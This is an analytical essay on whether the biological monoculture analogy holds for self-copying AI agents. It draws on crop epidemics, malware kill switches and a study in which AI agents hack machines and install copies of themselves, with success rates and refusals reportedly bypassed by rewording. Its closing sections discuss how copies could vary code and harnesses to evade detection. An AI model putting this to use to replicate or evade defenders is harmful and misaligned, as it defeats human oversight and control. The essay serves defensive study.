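# Where the biological monoculture analogy fails for self-copying AI agents

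## What the monoculture analogy says about copied AI agents

A monoculture is a large population whose members are all, or nearly all, genetically alike. Farmers plant monocultures because uniform crops ripen together, suit machines and yield well. But a disease that can kill one plant can often kill the rest. Disease tends to spread further in a genetically uniform population than in a mixed one, which biologists call the monoculture effect. Security researchers applied the idea to computers in the early 2000s.

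The monoculture idea is now relevant to AI agents, programs in which an AI model acts on a computer in pursuit of a goal. Some agents can copy themselves to other machines. These copies can be more exact than cloned plants, which are genetically identical to their parent except for rare mutations, because a file need not change at all when it is copied. If the analogy holds, a whole population of identical AI copies should be vulnerable to one well-chosen countermeasure, meaning anything defenders do to stop the copies, remove them or cut off their resources. Whether it holds depends partly on how monoculture affects crops, which is more complicated than usually described.

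### The corn blight of 1970

Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two inbred lines. Workers used to pull the tassels, the male flowers, off the mother line by hand to keep it from pollinating itself. In the 1960s most companies switched to mother lines with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which prevents the plant from making working pollen and so made detasseling unnecessary. Cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, carries a few genes of its own, which a corn plant inherits from its mother. By 1970, 85 to 90 percent of US corn had the Texas type, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

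Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had done little damage in the United States until the arrival of race T, a new strain that was highly virulent on corn with Texas cytoplasm. Race T appeared in scattered Midwestern fields in 1969, spread through the Southeast in the first half of 1970, and had reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August.

Estimates of the loss range from about 15 to 25 percent. Bauer compared the July yield forecast (83.1 bushels an acre) with the December estimate (71.7) and arrived at about 15 percent, some of it due to drought. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, give about 16 percent, or roughly $8 billion in today's money. Heistad (1984), in the radio report *Crop seeds, part 1*, gave 20 percent, and Shike, in *When the Corn Died*, gives 25. The lower figures look sounder,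 since Bauer's at least comes directly from the harvest numbers. On those figures, a crop with close to 90 percent of its plants susceptible to a virulent new disease lost about a seventh of its yield. Some fields lost nearly everything, but dry weather in the western Corn Belt held the fungus back there. Bauer points out that an epidemic needs a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and favourable weather, and this one would not have spread so widely without all three.

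The recovery was quick. Shike reports that seed companies had enough resistant and partly resistant seed to plant about half a crop in 1971, and that race T was no longer a problem by the 1972 planting season. The companies went back to detasseling and grew extra seed over the winter. But Bauer attributes the mildness of the 1971 blight mainly to a cool, dry stretch from mid-July to mid-August, and only secondarily to the new seed.

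Balint-Kurti and Pataky reject the textbook story that breeders blundered and call the epidemic bad luck, the unusual result of a useful technology, but there had been hints of the danger. Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist, recalls some of them in UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). While investigating yellow leaf blight, a different fungal disease, Worf and a colleague planted pairs of inbred lines that differed only in their cytoplasm, and only the plants with Texas cytoplasm proved susceptible. In the fall of 1968, Worf advised seed producers to return to normal cytoplasm on vulnerable sites, and the main distributor of inbred seed rebuked him in front of the audience. His warning concerned another fungus, so it didn't predict race T, but the trial did show that a single shared component could determine which plants got sick.

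Popular versions of the story tend to leave out that component. Art Hooker, a University of Illinois scientist whom Shike quotes, wrote in the spring of 1970 that breeders were using many different inbred lines, but that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform". Engineers call it common-mode failure when several supposedly different systems fail from one shared cause. The American chestnut is a starker case. The species was genetically varied, but a fungus all but destroyed it because the trees shared a susceptibility. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* treats such cases as unusual but draws the general lesson from them that uniformity alone does not make a crop vulnerable and variety alone does not protect it. The danger depends on how widely the population shares the particular trait that the disease exploits.

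### How much a mixed population gains

A simple model quantifies this. *Coevolutionary Epidemiology* (Lively, 2016) restates and extends a result Lively first derived in 2010 about the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new infections that each existing one causes. Spread dies out when R stays below 1.

A parasite has reproduction number R in a very large population where every host is susceptible to it. If the hosts are instead split into k equally common types and each parasite strain can infect only one type, a parasite still reaches as many hosts as before but can infect only one in k of them, so its reproduction number falls to R/k. Lively assumes that each strain infects only one type because a parasite has to match the host's own "self" markers to get past its defences.

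With R = 4, the cases come out like this:

- **k = 1.** Each infection causes 4 more. A hundred infections become 6,400 after three rounds.
- **k = 2.** The number falls to 2, and a hundred infections become 800. The epidemic is slower, but it is still an epidemic.
- **k = 8.** The number falls to 0.5. A hundred infections dwindle to about a dozen, and the disease dies out.

The threshold lies at k = 4, so a little variety slows this disease without stopping it.

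Lively's formula also applies when types are not equally common, which is the usual case. A strain that can infect a share h of the hosts has a reproduction number of h × R. If R had been 4 for race T (an illustrative figure; nobody measured it), its reproduction number would have been 3.4 to 3.6 with Texas cytoplasm in 85 to 90 percent of the crop. Cutting the susceptible share to half would have lowered that number to 2, still well above 1. This fits Bauer's view that the new seed alone does not explain the mild season of 1971.

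Lively then let the parasites evolve. Strains that infect common hosts multiply faster, so parasites tend to concentrate on the most common host type, and the average R rises above R/k. In one simulation, he introduced a single clone with a twofold reproductive advantage into a varied, sexually reproducing population. As the clone spread, the parasites' average reproduction number rose more than sixfold. The clone then declined, and the population settled into a mixture.

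These results assume that each strain can infect only one host type. Lively also considered the opposite case, where a host can resist only the one strain it matches. The average then becomes R × (1 − 1/k), so variety increases disease. With R = 4, the average is 2 for two host types and 3.5 for eight. He thinks neither extreme is strictly true. The evidence from real populations, which he calls sparse, mostly suggests that variety reduces disease. Still, whether variety protects a population depends on what the attacker has to match, and there is no reason to expect the answer for a fungus to apply to software.

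### The same argument about computers

In September 2003, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the monoculture analogy to computers, arguing that the dominance of Microsoft Windows was itself a security risk. The month before, a worm called Blaster had used a flaw in Windows to infect more than 1.4 million systems in under a month. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. The report said that society's aim "must be to break the monoculture" (quoted in the blog post *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). Dan Geer, who holds a doctorate in biostatistics, lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @Stake after the report came out (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006).

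In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Dave Aucsmith, Geer explained that an attack turns each victim into a new attacker. This is easiest when all machines are identical, because the attacking program then has no decisions to make and only has to find the next machine. Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money. An airline standardises its fleet to save on purchase and maintenance, even though one design fault could then ground every aircraft.

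In *Risks of Monoculture*, a 2004 column for *Communications of the ACM*, Mark Stamp was not sure the biological comparison was valid. He wrote that diseases find their hosts at random, while human attackers choose their targets and are drawn to a monoculture because the results are more spectacular. That would make the case for variety stronger in computing than in biology. But computers have to share protocols to communicate, and an attack on a shared protocol works however varied the software that implements it.

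Mike Gunderloy, a software developer, was more skeptical of the analogy. In ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, he noted that the Apache web server ran more sites than Microsoft's but had suffered no comparable worms, so popularity alone could not explain the damage. His better point was that a software company can start writing a patch, a change to software that closes a known weakness, while the worm is still spreading, whereas a farmer with blighted potatoes can only eat something else.

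In 2010 the security experts Bruce Schneier and Marcus Ranum revisited their disagreement about the 2003 report, which Schneier had co-written and Ranum had attacked. Schneier now conceded quite a lot. He wrote in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1 percent. Machines with the same operating system sit behind different firewalls, run different antivirus programs and have different patches installed, and the network as a whole can distribute fixes quickly. He also thought that two operating systems were little better than one, since the diversity of South American potatoes comes from hundreds of kinds. Lively's arithmetic supports this, because adding a second type only halves R, which a fast worm easily survives.

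Much of this dispute was about whether the benefits of variety outweigh its drawbacks, which is a separate question from whether uniformity is dangerous. Only the replies about patching and about incidental differences between machines address the danger. Both concern the computers under attack, because those were always the uniform population in this debate, and nobody was asking whether the worm's own uniformity was a weakness.

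### What self-copying agents can do now

With AI agents, the attacking program may itself be a large population of identical copies. A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself; here the word usually means an AI agent that installs and starts a working copy of itself on another computer. Such an agent consists of weights and a harness. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and an exact copy of them is a copy of the model. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

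In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how far current agents can get in copying themselves to other machines. They put an agent on one machine and a web application with a planted security flaw on another. In a single prompt, they instructed the agent to break in, obtain login details and set up a full copy of a model and its harness on the target. The agent received no further human help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered queries.

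Agents built on Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied their own weights. Agents built on Claude and GPT could not copy theirs, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep on their own servers, so these agents installed a Qwen model instead. The rates below leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies / runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
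| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 / 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 0 / 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 / 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 / 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 / 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0 / 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 / 36 | 33% |

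Some models often refused. The largest Qwen model declined in 77 of its 124 runs, although the researchers could often get around a refusal by describing the task differently. The 81 percent for Opus 4.6 is the most striking figure but also the furthest from self-replication, since the offspring was a different and weaker model than the parent. It is better read as a forecast of what downloadable models will do once they are as capable as Opus 4.6. The newest Claude and GPT models in the table date from February and March 2026. Rates rose steeply between releases, so later models very probably do better.

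Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different kind of flaw each time. The researchers then stopped it.

The targets were easy to attack because each had a simple flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where a successful intruder would find them. The researchers also gave the agent the target's address. Outside the laboratory, the agent would have to find machines that it could reach and break into, and that had the graphics processors to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* stresses that the test measured ability, not whether an agent would try this unprompted. The experts interviewed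 for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents.

A replicator's reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that each existing copy makes. It is roughly the success rate multiplied by the number of targets a copy attacks before someone removes it, so these percentages alone don't give R. At a 33 percent success rate, four attempts on machines this weak would give an R of about 1.3, enough to spread, while four attempts at 6 percent would give about 0.24.

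The copies were not perfectly uniform, either. Those that received their parent's weights had the same model, but Air and colleagues report that the installations differed in file locations, startup scripts and configuration formats. Some of that variety may come from the researchers, who varied file locations and startup scripts across their experiments. Either way, the copies resemble the corn in sharing one trait while differing in many others.

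### Who plays the crop and who plays the disease

Copied AI agents can take either part in the analogy, and a good deal of confusion comes from switching between the two without notice.

In this analogy, the copies are the crop and the disease is a countermeasure, such as a detection rule that recognises how the copies behave or an input that makes the model malfunction. Defenders want the disease to succeed, as farmers do when they release one to control a weed. This view predates AI agents. Stamp described virus writers who encrypted each new copy of a virus with a fresh key, so that a detector trained on one copy would miss the next. But the code that did the decrypting could not itself be encrypted, so detectors could look for it. It was a shared weakness, as Texas cytoplasm was in maize.

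Lively's formula applies only partly to this mapping. A blight spreads from plant to plant, but most countermeasures do not spread from copy to copy, so defenders have to get them to every copy. The term h still applies, as the share of the population that one countermeasure can hit. That share is potentially the whole population if the copies are identical, but only an eighth if there are eight equally common variants with no weakness in common. A variant is a copy that differs from the others in code, harness, weights or base model (the trained model on which the agent runs). Because the copies themselves spread, any survivors can rebuild the population.

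The analogy can also treat the computers as the crop and the copies as the disease, as in the 2003 debate, though the worm is now more capable. The similarity of the machines then matters much more than the similarity of the copies, because identical spores don't disadvantage a fungus while its host stays the same. The most important factor is how many machines share a flaw that the copies can use. Variety among the machines may also protect them less than it used to. In Palisade's tests, one model broke in through several different kinds of flaw, and researchers in Toronto have built an adaptive worm. Both results cast doubt on the assumption that each strain can infect only one type of host.

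Four differences between AI copies and plants affect the inference from clones, and three of them apply when the copies are compared to a crop. First, someone, perhaps the agent itself, can make the copies different on purpose. Second, the copies can reason about a countermeasure and try to avoid it. Third, copies that are already running can receive new code, instructions, knowledge or weights through an update channel. A corn plant can do none of this in the middle of a season. Breeders did vary and replace the corn crop after 1970, but they had to wait for the next planting.

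The remaining difference is central patching, which changes the computers, the crop in this analogy. Defenders can fix vulnerable computers while the agents are still on the network, whereas a farmer cannot make a planted field resistant during an outbreak. Even varied, well-informed copies gain nothing from their variety on a machine where every flaw they know how to use has been closed. However, patching the whole network does not remove copies already running on machines that their owners control.

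## What a single countermeasure does to a population of clones

Biologists have tested the monoculture effect in more than a hundred studies. It holds on average but varies widely between cases, and the evidence is thinnest for true clones.

Weeds are a better analogy for rogue AI copies than crops are, because people have deliberately released diseases and insects against weeds and recorded the results. Ordinary malware is a better analogy still, since its copies are often bit-for-bit identical.

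### How large the monoculture effect is

*Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 102 studies. Each study measured parasites (here including disease-causing microbes) in several populations of one species that differed in genetic diversity. Whether diversity protected populations depended heavily on the kind of study.

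| Kind of study | Number of studies | Parasitism in diverse populations, compared with uniform ones |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on crops | 55 | about 50% lower |
| Experiments on other organisms | 25 | about 20% lower |
| Surveys of natural populations | 22 | no consistent difference |

The crop figure is 51 percent when averaged over experiments and 42 percent when averaged over studies. In one trial that Gibson and Nguyen cite, mixing rice varieties halved the damage from rice blast, a fungal disease, and made fungicide unnecessary. The figure for other organisms is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 percent to just over 30 percent.

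Part of the gap between crops and other hosts comes from how researchers built the mixtures. In 54 of the 55 crop studies, they knew which varieties resisted the disease, and more than half of the uneven mixtures contained extra resistant plants. In 22 of the 25 other experiments, they mixed hosts without knowing which were resistant. So the crop figure partly measures the benefit of adding resistant plants, not just the benefit of variety. Gibson and Nguyen call the figure a best case and advise caution in extending it beyond crops.

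In surveys of natural populations, the average correlation between diversity and parasitism was −0.03, effectively zero, but individual surveys found strong correlations in both directions. Gibson and Nguyen suggest that one mechanism could produce both. Where hosts can't evolve quickly, low diversity leaves them vulnerable to disease. Where they can, parasites keep cutting down whichever type is most common, as in Lively's simulation, and the most heavily parasitised populations end up the most diverse. The surveys of threatened species did find more parasitism where diversity was low, but the data included only three such species.

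An earlier meta-analysis by Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019), *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, covered 23 studies and likewise found that diversity protects hosts outside farming. They found protection against microparasites, such as bacteria and viruses, but not against larger parasites, and the effect was stronger in the field than in the laboratory. Gibson and Nguyen tested parasite type and study setting on an overlapping set of experiments and found that neither explained the variation. They point out that Ekroth and colleagues included three field surveys with large effects, which may account for the disagreement.

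Paplauskas's *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (May 2026) merged the two datasets, leaving out plants, and reanalysed 211 comparisons from 48 studies. Diversity clearly reduced the success of specialist parasites, which infect a single host species. The estimated effect on generalists was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Ekroth and colleagues had concluded that host range made no difference, so the question is still open. If Paplauskas is right, the monoculture effect applies mainly to attackers that need a close match to their target.

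His results for asexual hosts should be the most relevant to clones, but they are imprecise. Diversity lowered parasitism by 0.36 standard deviations in asexual species, almost the same as the 0.40 in sexual ones. However, the confidence interval for asexual species runs from a reduction of 1.62 to an increase of 0.91.

### Uniformity as a gamble

Paplauskas found that, for asexual hosts, results varied much more among uniform populations than among diverse ones. Relative to the average, the spread was roughly twice as wide.

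Suppose a disease can infect one host type in four. A population with only one type has a one-in-four chance of being entirely susceptible, and otherwise it is entirely immune. In a population with many types, about a quarter of the hosts are susceptible every time. If the disease cannot pass from host to host, the expected loss is 25 percent in both populations, and uniformity only increases the variance.

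Against a countermeasure chosen at random, identical copies should do no worse on average than varied ones. Uniformity is a disadvantage when the threat is contagious, as in Lively's model, but most countermeasures against AI copies don't spread from one copy to another.

Defenders choose countermeasures deliberately. They can capture one copy, test countermeasures on it until one works, and expect that one to work on all the others. A fungus that attacks a farmer's crop isn't selected through this kind of advance testing. The monoculture effect from biology may therefore understate how much uniformity harms a population of copies, provided that defenders can capture a copy and deliver the countermeasure to the rest.

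The biological evidence for the all-or-nothing pattern is incomplete. Paplauskas's model predicts that outcomes vary most when a uniform parasite meets a uniform host, the case closest to using one countermeasure against identical copies. For specialist parasites, the data tend to support this prediction but are not conclusive. Also, 88 of the 89 comparisons with a uniform parasite came from laboratories, while most of those with a diverse parasite came from the field, so the difference between the two groups could partly be due to the setting.

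### Whether clonal weeds are easier to control

Biological control of weeds means releasing a plant's natural enemies, usually insects or fungi from its native range, where the plant has invaded. If genetic uniformity is a weakness, weeds that reproduce asexually should be easier to control than those that reproduce sexually. Burdon and Marshall (1981), in *Biological control and the reproductive mode of weeds*, checked this against 81 control attempts and found that control was effective significantly more often for the asexual species.

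According to *Choosing the target weed*, an online guide to weed control, Chaboudez and Sheppard objected in the mid-1990s that the weeds in the sample were not representative and that the result rested on correlation alone. The second objection is hard to answer because nobody can assign weeds to reproduce sexually or asexually, but a larger sample can address the first.

Panta, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2024), in *Traits of insect herbivores and target weeds*, analysed 881 releases of insects that had established and whose effect was known. Weeds that spread only vegetatively, through means such as runners or fragments, more often suffered heavy damage, defined as enough that no other control was necessary, than other weeds did. Weeds that spread only by seed mostly suffered slight damage or none.

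This supports Burdon and Marshall up to a point. However, some plants set seed without fertilisation (apomixis), and their seeds are clones of the mother. Panta and colleagues counted these plants with the sexual seed-producers, so they compared plants that set seed with plants that don't. A weed without seeds may be easier to suppress because it has no seed bank in the soil to regrow from. Panta and colleagues also found heavy damage more often among perennials and among weeds of rivers and lakes, but they tested each trait in a separate model. A floating perennial that spreads by fragments has all three traits, and we can't tell from these models which one made it vulnerable. An earlier analysis by Paynter and colleagues, which Panta and colleagues cite, did count apomictic plants as asexual and still found that projects against asexual weeds succeeded more often.

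I would not rely on any one of these studies alone, but their results are all in the same direction, so a moderate advantage against clonal weeds seems likely.

Even so, most attempts failed, although the ecologists who chose the insects had studied the target weeds. Only 199 of the 881 releases did heavy damage, and another 501 never established. Counting those 501, about one release in seven brought its weed under control without other measures. That figure covers weeds of every kind, and clonal weeds are presumably controlled more often.

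### Skeleton weed in Australia

The best-documented case of one disease against one clone is skeleton weed, *Chondrilla juncea*, a relative of the dandelion. *Biological control of skeleton weed*, a history by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, covers most of the case. The plant was first recorded near Wagga Wagga in 1917 and spread through the wheat belt of south-eastern Australia over the next three decades. In dry seasons it could cut yields by 80 percent, and its wiry stems jammed harvesters. Farmers in several areas gave up growing wheat.

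Skeleton weed is apomictic, so each plant's seeds are copies of it. Australia had three genetically distinct forms, known as A (narrow-leaf), B (intermediate) and C (broad-leaf). Form A was by far the most common and caused most of the damage.

In 1966 CSIRO researchers began to look for natural enemies in southern France and Spain. They found a rust fungus, *Puccinia chondrillina*, in places where the weed was 10 to 100 times scarcer than in Australia. It looked ideal, but the strains they collected did not attack form A. They extended the search eastwards in 1970, and the plant pathologist Siraj Hasan eventually found a strain that did attack it, named IT32, at Vieste in Italy.

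Australia released IT32 in 1971, after three years of testing the rust on other plants it might harm. CSIRO describes this as the first time in the recent history of plant quarantine that any authority had approved importing a plant disease to fight a weed. Australia also released a mite and a gall midge later that year. The rust caused a severe epidemic almost at once, repeatedly killing the weed's growth above ground. The roots used up their reserves more slowly, and the population took nine or ten years to collapse.

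Forms B and C, which IT32 could not infect, meanwhile spread through most of the land that form A had occupied. Burdon, Groves and Cullen (1982), in *The impact of biological control on the distribution and abundance of Chondrilla*, tracked the change from 1968 to 1980 and then tested the mechanism by growing forms A and C together. Without the rust, the two competed equally. When the researchers regularly infected form A, its plants shrank substantially, and the dry weight of form C rose by at least 10 percent because it could use some of the water, light and soil that form A had been using.

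CSIRO kept looking for strains that would attack the other two forms and made its last release in 1996, but none of the later introductions worked against them. Forms B and C never became as serious a problem as A, and CSIRO suggests this may be because they are less competitive. In the experiment, however, A did not outcompete C, although competition in a trial may not reflect competition in a wheat field. Skeleton weed is now a minor concern, and CSIRO puts the benefit at A$1.425 billion on an investment of A$12.7 million.

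Form A seems never to have recovered. *Skeleton weed rust fungus*, from Western Australia's agriculture department (DPIRD), still describes the rust as highly effective after more than 50 years in the country. A plant that copies itself so faithfully has few ways to escape a disease that matches it. The presence of other forms of skeleton weed in Australia limited the rust's success.

### Clones that outlast their parasites

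Some asexual lineages nevertheless survive for a long time. Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that live in ponds and damp moss, appear to have done without ordinary sex for tens of millions of years. Wilson and Sherman reported in 2010 that these animals can escape a deadly fungus by drying out completely and blowing away on the wind. The rotifers tolerate drying better than the fungus does, so some revive in a new place without it.

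This defence needs no variety. The rotifer that wakes up is as susceptible as before, but the parasite is somewhere else. Copies of software can be out of reach in a similar way, for example on a machine that is switched off. A countermeasure that acts only on running copies would miss them, even if it matched them exactly, and could affect them only if it were still in place when they started again.

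### WannaCry and the domain name

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It struck on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including many in Britain's National Health Service. It exploited a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already released a patch. Every infected machine passed on an identical file.

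Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the attack that afternoon without realizing it. As he recounts in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he ran a sample, saw it try to contact a web domain that nobody owned, and registered the domain. He did this routinely, and had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, because infected machines that contact them reveal where an infection is spreading.

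An employee then examined the code and told Hutchins that registering the domain had triggered the encryption on everyone's machines, while another researcher was saying the opposite on Twitter. Hutchins ran the sample twice to check. Nothing happened when the worm could reach the domain, but it encrypted his test machine when the domain was blocked, which showed that the registration was preventing the encryption.

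The worm quit whenever it got a response from the domain. Hutchins thinks its makers designed it this way to keep researchers from studying it. Some isolated test systems respond to requests for any domain, real or not, so a response from a nonexistent domain would suggest that the worm was running in a test system. Once the domain existed, every copy that could reach it quit as if it were in a test system, even on ordinary computers.

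This is the monoculture effect in nearly pure form. One registration worked across the world within hours because every copy contacted the countermeasure on its own, whereas defenders normally have to deliver a countermeasure to each copy.

MalwareTech warned at the time that registering the domain stopped only this sample, and that someone could still remove the domain check. New versions appeared within days. Some used a different domain, and researchers registered those too. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports one such registration on 15 May, after which infected machines contacted the new domain about once a second.

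A version without a working kill-switch check had appeared the day before. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, Peter Mackenzie of the security company Sophos traced what became of it by examining 5.1 million attempts to infect computers running Sophos software in the last three months of 2018. The attempts involved 12,481 different files. The original WannaCry accounted for only 40 of the attempts, few enough that they could have been tests. The kill switch stopped none of the 2,725 files that Sophos could obtain for analysis.

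The most common file, with 29 percent of the attempts, surfaced on 14 May 2017, two days after the outbreak. The next two most common were versions of it. Whoever made the changes edited the finished program, apparently without its source code, which suggests to Mackenzie that they were not WannaCry's creators.

Almost nobody noticed this second wave, because the ransomware part was damaged in all 2,725 files and they did nothing but spread. Mackenzie thinks this helped them, since owners have little reason to investigate a machine whose files still open. The damaged copies also kept the original out, because WannaCry skips machines that already have it. Form C had crowded form A in much the same way, although in the weed's case, the disease gave form C the advantage.

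The original WannaCry also persisted. Jamie Hankins, who registered the kill-switch domain with Hutchins, said it prevented about 60 million ransomware detonations in June 2019 alone. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* (2019) warns that the harmful versions could start spreading again if the original domains' registration ever lapsed.

The 12,481 files differed very little in the features that mattered to defences other than the kill switch. All of them relied on the same Windows flaw, so the same patch blocked them all. A single Sophos detection rule also caught every one of them, but Mackenzie used that rule to collect the files and would not have seen any that it missed. Still, the rule caught thousands of files that the kill switch could no longer stop.

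### EmoCrash and the faulty installer

Emotet was malware that spread by email, stole messages and installed other criminals' programs for a fee. Its operators ran three networks of infected machines and regularly sent them new code. In early February 2020 they released a major rewrite that changed how Emotet installed itself.

James Quinn, a researcher at the security company Binary Defense, found a way to exploit Emotet's new installer within two days. *EmoCrash* (Quinn, 2020) explains that the installer read a stored setting on the victim's computer without checking it properly. If a defender put a small piece of harmless data there in advance, Emotet would crash when it tried to install. This worked like a vaccine on clean machines and could also disable Emotet on infected ones.

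Binary Defense began sharing EmoCrash privately on 12 February, with strict instructions not to post it publicly, because the company worried that Emotet's operators would hear of the bug and fix it. Unlike the WannaCry domain, EmoCrash protected only the machines on which somebody had installed it, so secrecy limited how many machines it could protect. But telling more defenders about it might have alerted the operators sooner.

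The bug lasted 182 days, from 6 February to 6 August. But Emotet sent no spam from 7 February until 17 July while its operators worked on the code, so EmoCrash was tested against Emotet at full strength for only 20 days. During the quiet months, EmoCrash helped several organisations find and remove existing infections.

EmoCrash nearly stopped working in April, when the operators replaced the vulnerable installation method. But they left some of the old code in place to look for earlier installations, and Emotet still crashed when it ran that code. The crash now came after installation but before the malware could contact its operators. The August update removed the leftover code, and EmoCrash stopped working. Nothing in Quinn's account shows that the operators ever knew about the tool, and they may have removed the code as routine cleanup.

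Authorities took down Emotet's network in January 2021, but the malware was active again by November, according to Malpedia, a malware reference database.

### Where the replacements came from

Each of these countermeasures kept working against whatever it matched. Form A did not evolve resistance to the rust in half a century, and the original WannaCry file still quits when the domain responds. In every case the trouble came from something the countermeasure didn't match, and how much time the defenders gained depended on where that came from.

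In Australia the replacements were already growing in the same fields, so they spread as form A declined. With WannaCry, strangers produced a resistant version in two days, although it took longer to become dominant. With Emotet the delay was six months, mainly because the operators had no reason to hurry. A biologist predicting how long a new rust would be useful would ask which other forms of the weed were present, but for software it is more useful to ask who can edit it and whether they have noticed that they need to.

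The fate of the old population also differs. The rust has to stay in Australia and somebody has to keep renewing WannaCry's domains, because the original targets are still there long after something else has overtaken them. Emotet's operators could replace the code on the machines they already controlled, so a single update made EmoCrash useless, and no better-adapted rival had to displace the infected machines first.

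The successors were milder in two of the three cases. Forms B and C of skeleton weed did less harm to wheat than form A, and the WannaCry variants that took over could no longer encrypt anything. But milder successors can't be counted on. Nobody was breeding skeleton weed to be more damaging, and whoever edited WannaCry left its encryption, the most profitable part, broken. Emotet's operators depended on it for income, and the version that got past EmoCrash could still do everything the old one did.

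## Making copies different on purpose

An AI agent that can write software can make its copies differ before anyone attacks them, and so can a person who runs the agents. Skeleton weed and WannaCry depended on luck for their variation. Australia happened to have other forms of the weed when the rust arrived, and WannaCry's resistant variants came from strangers who edited the file.

Self-copying agents could vary four things in their copies, listed here from the one that takes the fewest resources to change to the one that takes the most: the program code, the harness and its instructions, the weights, and the base model. Rewriting the code changes only how the program is written, while a new harness also changes what the agent does. Each kind of change protects against some countermeasures but not others.

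### Rewriting the code

Antivirus software can recognise a malicious program by matching its whole file or a telltale fragment of it. A rewritten copy evades this check if nothing recognisable remains. The encrypted viruses Stamp described could be detected by their decrypting code, but a language model could in principle rewrite that code too.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an early attempt, a program that Google's analysts found in June 2025 and named PROMPTFLUX. It requests new code from Google's Gemini model that antivirus software won't recognise. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour. PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its developers had switched off the function that would have replaced the old code with the new, and the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device.

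Versions of PROMPTFLUX also shared a weakness, because each had to contain the same Gemini access key and the same code for requesting the next version. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the program and trained Gemini to refuse such requests. A thousand differently written copies would then all have lost their supply of new code, which is common-mode failure again. A replicator that carries its own model does not depend on a company in this way.

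Later finds were similar. In September 2025 Google's analysts began seeing the malware HONESTCUE, which they described the following February in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). HONESTCUE has Gemini write the code for its second stage, which downloads and runs another piece of malware, but it does not change its own code. The analysts suspected that it came from one person or a small group still testing the idea. The May 2026 edition describes HONESTCUE as modifying itself, but the more detailed February analysis explicitly says that it does not.

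Some AI-assisted disguises have reached real victims. The May edition covers two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that attackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. A language model had padded both with harmless filler to hide the malicious part. LONGSTREAM contains 32 separate checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time, a repetition that seems fairly distinctive and could make the malware easier to spot.

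How much does this help against current defences? McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, examined 405 samples that used AI in some way, for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 had turned up on computers running the company's endpoint protection. The rest existed only in test systems and on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. The company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, using the same methods that stop ordinary malware.

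Palo Alto Networks sells those products and could not count anything they missed, so their perfect record deserves some suspicion. But McBroom's explanation is sound. AI changes how someone writes the code, but a detector that watches what the program does will still work. The attackers Google follows don't seem to depend much on disguise either. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in November 2026 that they mostly still target known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and at greater scale (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

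Rewriting the code mainly defeats countermeasures that identify files. It doesn't protect the copies against a patch, a detector that monitors behaviour, or an input that makes the model itself malfunction.

### Changing the harness and instructions

A different harness can give a copy different tools, schedules, servers to contact and ways of storing what it has learned. This could weaken detectors that look for a pattern of behaviour. It could also remove accidental weaknesses in the ordinary software, such as WannaCry's domain check and the installer bug behind EmoCrash. Exploiting either weakness would not have stopped a whole population whose members had separately written software.

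Some behaviour is hard to vary because the agent can't do without it. A replicator has to get into other machines, move its weights and run them on a graphics processor. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model such as Qwen3.6-27B take up about 54 gigabytes. Compression makes the file smaller, but it would still be unusual for an office server to receive one, whatever harness comes with it.

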